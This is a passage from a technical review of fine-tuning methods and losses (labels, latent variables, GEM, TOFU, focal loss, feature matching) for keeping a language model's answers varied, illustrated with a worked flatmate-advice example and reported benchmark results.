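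Labels can also let a model give a kind of answer that its training data doesn't include for a particular prompt. If the only reference answer to the flatmate request is direct advice, a model trained on hundreds of other requests with the label "asks first" may still respond to that label with a sensible question about the kitchen. This works only if the label means the same thing on every prompt.

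Someone still has to choose z when a user sends a request, and the choice determines which of the three goals from the first section the model can meet:

| Choice of label | What users receive |
|---|---|
| Always "direct" | one acceptable kind of answer |
| At random, 60% "direct" and 40% "asks first" | the writers' own split |
| Each label in turn | both kinds for every prompt |
| The user's own choice | the kind the user wants, if the user knows the labels |

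A second model could learn to predict the label from the prompt. But with one reference per prompt, it would have only one training label per prompt, so the original problem would recur.

Castillo and colleagues train their models from the start of pretraining with labels that describe the content of the next stretch of text. When nobody supplies labels, the model predicts them and uses the ones with the highest scores. The number of labels is random, but taking the top scores favours common kinds of text, much as greedy decoding does.

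If the choice is left to the model, incidental cues in the text can also sway it. A model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit without labels has to infer the source from the text so far, and Castillo and colleagues point out that a few Reddit-like sentences could make it write like Reddit. The capital letters in the earlier example were another such cue. A label overrides these cues only if the model relies on it, so the researchers spliced documents together to make the preceding text a less reliable guide to the source, and built the network so that the text could not alter its representation of the labels. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept following the labels under adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods on comparable open models.

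### Hidden variables that the model ignores

Labelling answers by hand is expensive, so dialogue researchers tried to have models discover the kinds themselves. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) adapted a method from image generation. During training, a recognition network reads the prompt and the reference and produces a hidden variable z. A decoder then has to write the reference from the prompt and z. Training maximises

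E[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

where q is the recognition network's distribution over z. The expectation rewards values of z that help predict the reference. The KL term charges for whatever z reveals that the prompt alone could not. At test time there is no reference to read, so the system draws z from p(z | x).

The decoder tends to ignore the hidden variable z. Bowman and colleagues had already reported this failure, which the 2017 paper calls the vanishing latent variable problem. According to *Variational Transformers for Diverse Response Generation* (2020), a powerful autoregressive decoder learns early on to predict each word from the previous ones, so z never holds anything useful and the system becomes an ordinary model.

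The flatmate example shows why the objective doesn't prevent this. If z records whether the answer asks a question, the loss on the first token falls from 0.673 to zero, but the KL term adds the same amount on average, so the total is unchanged. An autoregressive model can already represent the writers' mixture without z, so using z doesn't improve the likelihood.

### Scores for quality and style

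SteerLM, from 2023, uses labels with a stated meaning. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), one model learns to predict ratings of answers and then labels a larger dataset, and another model is fine-tuned on prompts with those ratings attached. The attributes in the original method included quality, helpfulness and humour. In one run, the rating model predicted nine attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

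When z is a helpfulness score, nearly everyone would choose the top value at test time. But if raters consider clarifying questions less helpful than immediate advice, as the automated judge in the earlier section did, choosing the top value suppresses those questions. When z is a humour score, no value is best, so somebody has to decide how much humour a given user wants.

The model may also not deliver what the label requests. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method does nothing explicit to make answers match the requested attributes a. Its successor, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers from the original model and trains towards the distribution given by Bayes' theorem:

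p(y | x, a) ∝ p(a | x, y) × p(y | x)

An answer gains probability when the rating model scores it as likely to have the requested attributes. In a separate test, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that SteerLM moved far from the fine-tuned model it started from and reached a very high perplexity. That test used different data and a different training procedure from the original, so the result may not apply to SteerLM as published.

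### Numbered possibilities

Mai and Carson-Berndsen (2024), in *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning*, used labels that have no meaning. They had GPT-4o write four different replies to each of 1,000 dialogues and gave each reply a random number from 1 to 9. They then trained the model with prompts to consider the possible replies and give the one with that number. An added loss, adapted from the unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues, lowers the probability of each reply when the prompt contains the number of one of the other three. At test time, the system draws several numbers at random and generates a reply for each.

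But a random number carries no information about the answer. On a new prompt, possibility 4 is as likely to be a question as direct advice. Averaged over many random assignments, every number is paired with the same mix of replies to encourage and discourage, so a perfectly fitted model would treat all nine alike. A model could learn which number goes with which reply only for the prompts it was trained on.

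The added loss can increase variety even without the numbers. Suppose the four references come from the flatmate writers, and each of the three discouraged replies has the paper's weight of 0.5. The average loss at the first token is then lowest when "Talk" has a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.6. This makes the writers' split nearly even, with questions slightly favoured.

Mai and Carson-Berndsen compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of pairs. They sampled five replies to each of 300 test dialogues and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning. A reply counted as incoherent if two judge models both rated it below 6 out of 10. For Mistral 7B, the results were:

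| Training data | Temperature | Diversity | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 prompts, one reference each | 1.0 | 0.495 | 2.6% |
| 4,000 prompts, one reference each | 1.25 | 0.535 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 prompts, four references each | 0.75 | 0.522 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 prompts, four references each | 1.0 | 0.565 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 prompts, four numbered references each | 0.5 | 0.530 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 prompts, four numbered references each | 0.75 | 0.585 | 3.9% |

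When about 4% of replies were incoherent, using four references instead of one raised diversity by about 0.03, and adding the numbers and the extra loss raised it by another 0.02. With Llama 2, the numbered method's diversity was only 0.004 higher than that of four plain references, though it also produced fewer incoherent replies (6.3% against 7.2%).

Mai and Carson-Berndsen also tested a hidden-variable method on Mistral. It reached a diversity of 0.52 with 8.1% of replies incoherent, and filtering out the less coherent replies lowered these figures to 0.50 and 4.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on one reference per prompt did slightly better than that at a temperature of 1.25, so the hidden variable brought no visible benefit.

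In another test, each chatbot invented a character to play in each of 300 conversations. More than three quarters of the original Mistral model's characters lived in the United States. The entropy of the characters' traits, averaged over age, gender, location, education and occupation, was 1.5 for the original model, 1.8 after training on one reference per prompt, 2.1 with four, and 2.5 with numbered references.

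### Do references under the same prompt interfere?

Prefix-Conditioned SFT, a method presented at ACL 2026, gives each reference answer to a prompt a different prefix, so that no two share the same prompt. The rationale is the claim that several references under an identical prompt interfere with each other and can reduce diversity.

The Mistral and Llama 2 results count against this claim as a general rule. Training on four references with identical prompts produced more varied replies than training on one, and fewer incoherent replies once the temperatures were adjusted. But GPT-4o wrote the four references as a list and was instructed to make them differ. Four independent answers from the same source might have overlapped much more.

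Extra references can improve a model's fit without making its answers more varied. In the experiments by Amin and colleagues, extra references lowered the loss, but the answers became slightly less varied.

A fall in diversity after adding references therefore doesn't by itself show interference, because the references may be less varied than the model was. Interference would mean that the model fits the references worse than it could, or that its answers vary less than the references do. Conflicting references push the model in opposing directions, but that isn't interference, because the pushes balance when the model gives each kind of answer as often as the writers do.

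Distinct prefixes remove the conflict on the training prompts, but whether they help on new prompts depends on what they contain. A prefix that describes the answer works like "asks first", while an arbitrary prefix has the same weakness as a random number.

Arbitrary changes to a prompt can still have some effect, at least in image generation. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the numerical representation of each prompt during training made the images more varied, even when the test prompts had no noise. Adding noise only at test time had no noticeable effect, so the noise was not working as a label that a user could set to choose a kind of image. The experiment used reinforcement learning rather than imitation of references, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a language model.

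### Several roles in one answer

For questions of opinion, a natural choice of z is the person whose view the answer gives. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to name roles that are likely to disagree about a question. The model reasons several times from each role's point of view, and a majority vote within each role picks the reasoning to keep. The researchers then join the reasoning of three roles, in random order, into a single reference. They used three because further roles added few new opinions.

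This deliberately blends several values of z in the same answer instead of choosing one. The answer can stay coherent because the text marks whose view comes next. If the roles should agree on a question, the final answer follows the majority. Otherwise, it weighs the different views.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 2,700 such examples raised its accuracy on BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions, from 62.5% to 85.9%. On GlobalOpinionQA, where the correct answer depends on whose opinion the question asks for, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 43.1%, but prompting the original model to criticise and revise its own answer also gave 43.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both accuracy and varied reasoning then raised the figure to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of wording and structure within a chain of reasoning, so their diversity scores don't measure how much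 separate answers to the same question would differ.

### Examples in place of a label

A user may have examples of the kind of answer she wants without knowing what it is called, and the model can infer z from them. Suppose 60% of writers usually give direct advice, 40% usually ask a question first, and each does the opposite one time in ten. With no examples, the chance that a writer's next answer opens with a question is 42%. After one earlier answer by the same writer that opens with a question, it should be 79%, and after two it should be 89%.

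Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to update in this way "in-context steerability", and their method, Spectrum Tuning, trains for it. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers or a series of poems in the same form, in random order. The loss covers only the outputs. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the source might produce. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. In 20% of sequences, the description is missing and the loss excludes the first output, so the model has to work from examples alone.

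The training data comes from a collection of more than 90 tasks, including opinions, individual preferences and random draws. Sorensen and colleagues trained three models for one pass over about 39,000 sequences, then compared them on held-out tasks with the original pretrained versions and the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Averages over the three models were:

| Version | Valid, distinct outputs in 100 | Mismatch with target distribution |
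|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.8 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 0.069 |

The count of outputs covers 22 tasks with checkable answers, where the prompt gives a description but no examples. It treats any two different strings as distinct, so it measures how many wordings the model covers more than how many kinds of answer. The instruction-tuned models' outputs were mostly valid but repetitive, while the pretrained models' outputs were varied but valid less than 20% of the time.

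Mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution and the target distribution, which is the average of their KL divergences from their midpoint. It is zero when the two match exactly. Most of the targets were distributions of human responses. Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost one.

The gains in steerability were smaller. Compared with the pretrained models, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons but raised accuracy in only three and reduced it in two. The method mostly preserved an ability that ordinary instruction tuning damages. In 76 comparisons on tasks that required adapting to examples, the instruction-tuned model was significantly less accurate than the pretrained one in 35 and more accurate in seven.

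Sorensen and colleagues also trained on just the first output of each sequence, which is ordinary fine-tuning with one reference per description. Given only a description, this version produced 37.9 valid, distinct outputs and a mismatch of 0.067, about the same as the full method. Given three examples and no description, it did worse, with 33.0 valid outputs compared with 42.1 for the full method. Training on groups of outputs therefore seems to help the model use examples, while the coverage came mainly from the data. With equal amounts of data, training on tasks with many right answers gave 21.8 valid, distinct outputs, compared with 12.7 for tasks with a single right answer.

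On general capability tests, the resulting models performed about as well as the pretrained models and worse than the instruction-tuned ones. Human annotators also judged one Spectrum-tuned model's answers to two sets of open-ended chat prompts. It produced more distinct, usable answers than the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions on one set, but no more than the pretrained version on the other. Many prompts in that second set had specific requirements, such as "In five words", which the Spectrum-tuned model often failed to follow.

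## Can a different token-level loss keep good alternatives?

Instead of adding labels or references to the training data, a developer can change the loss so that some reference tokens affect the model more than others. Losses that weaken updates from tokens the model already predicts well leave more probability for other answers, while losses that weaken updates from low-probability tokens leave less.

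### Three losses on the same split

Six of the ten flatmate answers open with "Talk" and four with "Have". If the model gives "Talk" probability q, cross-entropy training changes that token's logit in proportion to 0.6 − q on average, so the model settles at the same 60/40 split.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies the loss on each reference token by the model's current probability for that token. Training treats this weight as a constant when it computes the update. A "Talk" reference then pushes the logit up by q(1 − q) instead of 1 − q, and a "Have" reference pushes it down by (1 − q)q instead of q. The average push is

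0.6 q(1 − q) − 0.4 (1 − q)q = 0.2 q(1 − q)

This is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the two kinds of reference never balance and the model moves towards 100/0. A 51/49 split would end the same way. But the push shrinks near q = 0 and q = 1, so a short training run may stop well before 100/0.

The result makes sense because this update maximises the chance that a token drawn from the model matches the reference token. Similarly, someone who bets repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time wins most often by always betting on heads.

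The argument for Dynamic Fine-Tuning starts by rewriting ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. In that form, the model's reward for reproducing a reference is divided by its probability of doing so, so a reference token with a probability of 1% has its reward multiplied by 100. Dynamic Fine-Tuning removes this factor. *On the Generalization of SFT* argues that this stops training from concentrating on unlikely reference tokens and makes updates more stable. The method weights each token separately because weights for whole answers can be numerically unstable.

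GEM, short for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization, moves the split the other way. Li and colleagues, who gave the "coffee" and "tea" example, designed it to preserve variety. It compares the references with a sharpened copy of the model's distribution,

sᵢ = qᵢ^(1/β) / Σ qⱼ^(1/β)

where β is between 0 and 1. If s is the sharpened probability of "Talk", the average push is 0.6 − s, so training settles when the sharpened copy is at 60/40. The model itself must then be flatter than that, with probabilities proportional to the writers' frequencies raised to the power β. At β = 0.7, the probability of "Talk" is

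0.6^0.7 / (0.6^0.7 + 0.4^0.7) ≈ 0.57

Of these losses, only cross-entropy is minimized when the model matches the writers' own split between answers. Dynamic Fine-Tuning suits a developer who wants one acceptable answer and trusts the majority, while GEM suits one who wants the model to keep a range of answers. With few references, however, cross-entropy often produces a model whose answers vary less than the writers' do. A loss that flattens the distribution may then bring the model closer to the writers' 60/40 split, because the flattening partly offsets the lost variety.

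### The two players in GEM

GEM trains the model against a controller, a second distribution over tokens that determines which tokens lose probability. The model minimises

log q(token drawn from the controller) − log q(reference token)

averaged over the controller's draws. The controller maximises

average log q(token drawn from the controller) + β × (entropy of the controller)

where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The best controller is the sharpened distribution s, which a program can compute directly from the model's logits. GEM therefore needs no second network and takes about as long to train as cross-entropy.

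When β is 1, the controller equals the model and GEM becomes cross-entropy. Smaller values concentrate the losses on the most probable tokens and protect the rest. In the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third token is the reference, one update changes the logits in proportion to:

| Loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (reference) | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
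| GEM, β = 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |
| GEM, β = 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

At β = 0, only the most probable token loses probability, which Li and colleagues call a sparse update. Training on a reference token also stops once that token is the most probable. With small steps, the four probabilities end near 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, whereas cross-entropy would keep raising the third towards 1.

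But that stopping rule applies only at β = 0, and the main experiments used β = 0.7. If a context has just one reference token, memorisation is still the optimum for GEM at 0.7, which keeps raising that token's probability towards 1 as cross-entropy does, but more slowly. When the reference token has 90% of the probability and a single alternative has the rest, the gradient on the reference token's logit has a size of about 0.04 under GEM, compared with 0.10 under cross-entropy.

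Li and colleagues also prove that GEM's optimum minimises the reverse KL divergence minus a bonus for entropy. The bonus explains why GEM doesn't limit the model to a single kind of answer, unlike reverse KL in the German translation example.

A simpler idea is to add an entropy bonus to cross-entropy, but this can raise the probability of tokens that no writer would use. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, about as many as Llama 3 has, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the best of the three values Li and colleagues tried. For the flatmate example, the optimum gives "Talk" about 47%, "Have" 33% and all the unused tokens together 20%. A weight of 0.01 avoids this but hardly flattens the 60/40 split. In practice, when a model was trained with the bonus, its sentences contained fragments of code and foreign words. GEM's optimum gives unused tokens no probability, because zero raised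 to the power β is still zero.

### Results in chat, code and forgetting

For their main experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers:

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the next token | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat: win rate against GPT-4, one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat: win rate against GPT-4, best of 32 answers | 47.3% | 50.4% |
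| HumanEval: one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval: 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average points lost on six general tests | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Single answers were about equally good under both losses, and the gains appeared when the model could try many times. (The paper's introduction reports larger gains, of 5 points in chat and 8 in code.) In chat, a reward model picked the best answer, and the win rate also came from reward scores rather than human judgements. The HumanEval result is stronger evidence because it depends on whether programs run correctly.

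Lowering β helped only up to a point. In chat with 32 answers, the win rate rose from 47.5% at β = 1 to 49.4% at 0.8 and 50.4% at 0.7, then fell slightly to 50.1% at 0.6.

The general tests measured forgetting. GEM also left the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values. A lower learning rate or fewer passes over the training data might have had a similar effect, since either would have moved the parameters less.

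### Is GEM more than a higher temperature?

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM produces exactly the same updates as cross-entropy with a temperature of β applied during training. The temperature-scaled loss for a reference token y is −β log s_y. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token j is sⱼ − 1 if j is the reference token and sⱼ otherwise, which is also the derivative of the GEM loss.

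GEM with β = 0.7 therefore amounts to training at a temperature of 0.7 and then sampling at 1. With unlimited data and a model that can fit it, this is equivalent to training with ordinary cross-entropy and sampling at 1/0.7, or about 1.43. GEM then has the same weakness as sampling at a high temperature, which is that it gives too much probability to bad tokens. If two good tokens each have 49.5% in the data and 10,000 bad ones split the remaining 1% evenly, GEM's optimum gives the bad ones about 34% in total.

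Klypa and Cherednichenko reply that fine-tuning stops before the model reaches the optimum, so using GEM can give different results from raising the temperature after training. Suppose a pretrained model gives the right token 99% and 10,000 bad tokens share the other 1%. Sampling at a temperature of 1.43 evens out the probabilities at every token, which here raises the bad tokens' share to about 39%. A short run of GEM barely changes predictions that are already this good, so the bad tokens keep about 1%.

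Temperature also can't explain some of the results. Changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable, so it has no effect on greedy decoding. With greedy decoding on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, GEM scored 51.3% and cross-entropy scored 49.7%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but together with the reduced forgetting, it suggests that GEM changes more than the spread of the samples.

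It is harder to tell what causes the gains from repeated sampling. Li and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6 in their chat and code tests. If GEM's only effect were the one at its optimum, the cross-entropy model would match it when sampled at a temperature of about 0.86. They argue that a higher temperature gives too much probability to nonsense tokens, but that objection is weak here because 0.86 is still below 1. Neither they nor Klypa and Cherednichenko include this comparison in their results.

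Verine and colleagues made a similar comparison for another loss, which they call c-Div. It multiplies the loss on each reference token by qᵏ, where q is the model's probability for that token. Setting the average push on every logit to zero gives

pᵢ qᵢᵏ = qᵢ Σ pⱼ qⱼᵏ

where pᵢ is the share of writers who use token i. The sum is the same for every token, so qᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1−k)). With k = −0.4, the setting they used most, this turns 60/40 into 57/43, almost the same as GEM.

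The paper tested a modified loss, c-Div, by fine-tuning a small model, Olmo-1B, to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code. c-Div at a temperature of 1 did slightly better than cross-entropy at 1.6, solving 21% of problems on one attempt and 71% within 100, compared with 20% and 67%. But cross-entropy at a temperature of 1 solved 42% on one attempt and 79% within 100, so flattening the distribution by either method made it less likely that at least one of 100 programs would work. The size of c-Div's lead over the higher temperature is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports 30% and 76% for what appears to be the same setting.

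Verine and colleagues nevertheless count c-Div as improving coverage, because they measure coverage on this task as pass@100 minus pass@1. A method can raise that difference just by lowering pass@1.

### Focal loss, TOFU and λ-PR

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where researchers used it to stop common, easy examples from dominating training. For a reference token with probability q, it is

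−(1 − q)^γ log q

where a larger γ gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. When a context has one reference token, the update points in the same direction as a cross-entropy update but has a different size. Klypa and Cherednichenko give the multiplier as

g(q, γ) = (1 − q)^γ − γq(1 − q)^(γ−1) log q

With γ = 3, the multiplier is about 1.29 when the model gives the reference token 10%, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%, so training on a reference token almost stops once the model gives it 90%. In the flatmate example, when the model matches the writers' own split, "Have" references get larger multipliers than "Talk" references, and the model settles at about 53/47.

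TOFU, short for Tempered Focal loss, combines this multiplier with GEM. For a reference token y, the loss is

−g(q_y, γ) × β log s_y

Training treats g as a constant and computes it from the original probability rather than the sharpened one. Sharpening makes unlikely tokens even less likely, so a multiplier based on s would give too much weight to the least likely tokens. Klypa and Cherednichenko chose γ = 3 and β = 0.8, and these values also give about 53/47 on the flatmate example.

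λ-PR, the other loss in their comparison, comes from Verine and colleagues. For the token at position l in an answer of L tokens, it multiplies the cross-entropy loss by

λ^((l−1)/L) × q / (α + (1 − α)q)

if q is at most a threshold δ, and by zero otherwise. Here α is a small constant and

δ = αλ^(1/L) / [1 − (1 − α)λ^(1/L)]

With λ below 1, later tokens count for less, and the threshold removes tokens the model already predicts. The threshold, δ, can be extremely low. In one experiment, λ was 0.1 and α was 10⁻⁵, which makes δ about 0.0004 for a 100-token answer. The probabilities of "Talk" and "Have" would normally both be far above that, so training would ignore these tokens and leave the split between them where pretraining put it, apart from side effects of other updates.

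Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated their Alpaca experiment with each of these losses. For OLMo-2-13B, the results were:

| Loss | Small prompts: Self-BLEU | Small prompts: quality (0–5) | NoveltyBench: distinct answers in 10 | NoveltyBench: usefulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
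| λ-PR | 3.2 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 1.3 |

Focal loss, GEM and TOFU all reduced the overlap in wording with little drop in quality. They also produced more distinct answers on NoveltyBench, though TOFU's advantage over GEM was small. The ranking was the same for this model when answers could be up to 256 tokens long instead of 64, and when UltraFeedback replaced Alpaca.

λ-PR produced the most varied answers and the worst ones. It left the model more varied than before fine-tuning, when its Self-BLEU was 13.9, but much less coherent. One plausible reason is that the loss trains mainly on tokens the model considers very unlikely. The effect depends on the model and settings, however. When Verine and colleagues used λ-PR to train Olmo-1B on stories, the share of its stories that resembled human ones stayed at 81%, while its coverage of the human stories rose from 8.9% to 12.6%.

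The Alpaca comparison sampled every model at a temperature of 1. By the equivalence proof, a fair test of GEM would also include a model trained with cross-entropy and sampled at a temperature of 1.43, and a fair test of TOFU would include the cross-entropy model at several higher temperatures. Without those runs, the table shows that the losses increase variety, but not that a developer needs a new loss to do so.

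### More problems solved, fewer correct attempts

Klypa and Cherednichenko also fine-tuned three mathematics models on worked solutions and sampled 16 answers to each test problem. Coverage here means pass@16, and average success is the share of all answers that are correct:

| Test and model | Cross-entropy: coverage (average success) | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen 7B | 84.8% (54.2%) | 83.2% (59.0%) | 86.0% (53.8%) |
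| Minerva, Qwen 7B | 30.9% (15.1%) | 34.9% (15.1%) | 38.6% (14.7%) |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 81.7% (60.1%) | 76.2% (61.5%) | 88.0% (46.8%) |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek 7B | 76.0% (48.0%) | 72.4% (51.2%) | 79.0% (47.5%) |

TOFU had the highest coverage in all nine combinations of test and model, but its average success was below that of cross-entropy in eight. The paper describes average success as unchanged or slightly lower, which understates the 13-point drop for Qwen 7B on GSM8K.

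Coverage can rise while average success falls because the correct answers are spread over more problems. On GSM8K, Qwen 7B trained with cross-entropy was right on about 74% of its attempts at the problems it solved at least once (60.1/81.7). With TOFU, it solved more problems but was right on only about 53% of its attempts at them. TOFU would help a developer who can check all 16 answers, but a student who gets only one would be better off with cross-entropy.

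The sampling temperatures also differed. Models trained with cross-entropy were sampled at temperature 1, while those trained with GEM and TOFU were sampled at 0.3 because their results varied too much between runs at 1. TOFU's average success was lower even though lower temperatures usually make single attempts more accurate. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the losses from those of the temperatures, and cross-entropy at 0.3 might have had a higher average success than any of the three had in this comparison.

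### Losses that discard unlikely references

Several earlier losses were designed to do the opposite. They reduced the influence of references to which the model gave a low probability, to stop it from imitating noisy data and producing poor text.

Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto proposed in 2020, ignores a share of the references, chosen as the least likely under the current model, so the ignored set changes as the model learns. Suppose that share is a quarter, the model already favours "Talk", and the answers differ in likelihood only because of their openings. Every ignored reference then opens with "Have". Out of every 100 references, 60 "Talk" answers and 15 "Have" answers remain, so the model moves to 80% "Talk" and 20% "Have".

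GOLD (Pang and He, 2021) treats the references as data for reinforcement learning. One version multiplies the loss on each token by the square root of the token's probability. This is the k = ½ case of the c-Div formula, so the optimum is proportional to the squares of the writers' frequencies, and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. Dynamic Fine-Tuning is the extreme case, k = 1.

TaiLr, from Ji and colleagues in 2023, was meant to minimise total variation distance. It uses the weight q / (α + (1 − α)q), which λ-PR later adopted. Verine and colleagues show that its optimum differs from the writers' distribution by moving probability from rare tokens to common ones. At α = 0.1, a 60/40 split between two tokens becomes 62/38. At the far smaller values they tested, the split barely changes.

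The table compares these weights with those of focal loss:

| Loss | Weight when the reference has 1% | Weight when it has 90% | What 60/40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1.11 | 0.004 | 53/47 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 60/40 |
| TaiLr, α = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 62/38 |
| GOLD | 0.10 | 0.95 | 69/31 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 0.01 | 0.90 | 100/0 |

Verine and colleagues measured the results on stories generated by Olmo-1B. GOLD raised precision, the share of the model's stories that resemble human ones, from 81.4% to 99.3% but lowered recall from 8.9% to 0.2%. Loss truncation raised precision only to 85.5% and didn't change recall, and TaiLr slightly raised both.

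These losses can't separate noise from rare good answers, because their weights depend only on the probability the model gives each reference token. Suppose one reference begins with stray text from a web page's menu and another begins by suggesting a cleaning rota. If the model gives both opening tokens 0.1%, Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies both losses by 0.001. Focal loss multiplies both by about 1.02, so it preserves both equally well.

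More data doesn't solve the problem. If one writer in a hundred suggests a rota and the others split about 60/40 between two other answers, the probability the model gives the rota converges to 1% with cross-entropy, about 0.02% with GOLD, and zero with TaiLr at α = 0.1. Discarding unlikely references makes sense when most of them are mistakes, but a developer has to check that by reading them or by using a measure of quality other than the model's own probability.

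### Alternatives that no reference contains

Raising the weight of rare references can't recover an answer that the references don't contain. All these losses depend on the pretrained model to supply it. Suppose the only reference for the flatmate request opens with "Talk", and the pretrained model gives "Have" and "Ignore" 10% each. "Have" would begin a useful question, and "Ignore" would begin bad advice. Cross-entropy lowers both logits by the same amount. GEM, focal loss and TOFU change that amount, but each still lowers both logits equally.

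Reference answers to other prompts can help. If hundreds of them open with a question, training on them may raise the probability of "Have" here too. But this also happens with cross-entropy. A loss that keeps the model closer to its pretrained state preserves good alternatives only to the extent that the pretrained model already preferred them to bad ones.

In one example, Klypa and Cherednichenko asked a model for a funny joke. Its ten answers after cross-entropy training contained only five different jokes. After TOFU training, it told about twice as many, but several made no sense, including one about firefighters who fight "because they have nine lives".

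A model that gives more probability to alternatives can also comply more often with requests it usually refuses. Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B had learned to refuse some dangerous requests before they were fine-tuned on Alpaca. Each fine-tuned model then gave ten answers to each of 100 malicious instructions. Qwen failed to refuse in 54.4% of its answers after cross-entropy training, 56.8% after TOFU and 61.9% after GEM. For Phi-4, the figures were 49.3%, 52.4% and 56.7%. On a second set of harmful requests, the differences were smaller and TOFU did better than cross-entropy for Qwen, so the increase isn't consistent.

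## What changes when whole answers are compared instead of tokens?

The losses in the previous section all use teacher forcing, which scores the model's prediction of each token given the reference's earlier tokens. When the model generates text on its own, an odd early token can lead it into contexts that its training never covered. A sequence-level objective deals with this by sampling text from the model during training and comparing the samples with the references.

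In principle, cross-entropy is enough, because a model at its optimum also gets whole answers right. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, accept this but note that real models always have some error left, and that teacher forcing does nothing about how the error spreads. They cite a 2019 study by Braverman and colleagues, who found that models became less certain about the next token as they generated more text, whereas a perfect model's uncertainty would stay level.

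However, comparing whole answers brings a new risk of penalizing good answers that differ from the reference. Suppose the only reference for the flatmate request is "Talk to her this week, before you get angrier", and the model samples "Have you told her that it bothers you?" The sample is just as good, but a method that counts every difference from the reference as a mistake will teach the model to stop asking questions.

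### Matching the average features of answers

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning compares answers by their features. In the full paper on the method, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, use a frozen copy of the starting model to read a prompt and an answer. Its internal activations at three depths form a long list of numbers, φ(y). The loss for a prompt is

‖ average φ over the model's answers − average φ over the writers' answers ‖²

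When each prompt has only one reference, the loss uses that reference's features in place of the writers' average. This adds the variance of the writers' features to the expected loss. Training can't change that variance, so the average update stays the same.

Suppose there are just two features, one marking direct advice and one marking a question. If the model gives direct advice with probability q, the loss against all ten writers is 2(q − 0.6)², which is zero at the writers' 60/40 split.

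Sampling tokens isn't a smooth operation, so the method uses reinforcement learning. Each sampled answer ŷ earns the reward

2 φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the model's other samples)

The first part rewards similarity to the reference, and the second, the diversity term, penalises similarity to the model's other answers. Averaged over the ten writers, direct advice gets a reward of 1.2 − 2q and a question gets 2q − 1.2, where q is the fraction of the model's answers that give direct advice. If the model gives direct advice 90% of the time, more advice gets −0.6 and a question gets +0.6, so the question isn't treated as a negative example even though most references differ from it. The two rewards are equal when the model gives direct advice 60% of the time and asks a question 40% of the time.

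If the only reference is direct advice, the score for asking a question is −2(1 − q), which stays negative until the model stops asking. Comparing features makes the comparison less strict for paraphrases, since "Speak to her soon" should have similar features to "Talk to her this week". It helps a different kind of answer, such as a question, only to the extent that it shares features with the reference.

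The balance also depends on the weight of the diversity term. If a developer multiplies the term by α, the model settles at q = 0.5 + 0.1/α. The split is 70/30 at α = 0.5, and the model gives only direct advice when α is 0.2 or below.

Averages can hide blending too. In the earlier example of curt advice and warm questions, a model that chooses its opening and tone independently gets the average of each feature right, but almost half its answers pair an opening with the wrong tone. Features that record the combination would expose the error. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that their thousands of features come close to being rich enough, but they don't test this.

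### Eight tokens at a time

The experiments differ from this simple calculation. The model generates only eight tokens at a time for code and four for translation, starting from many points inside the reference. Most comparisons therefore still follow the writer's own text, and only those near the start of an answer are relevant to the choice between advising and asking. But the model's features also matched better over much longer continuations.

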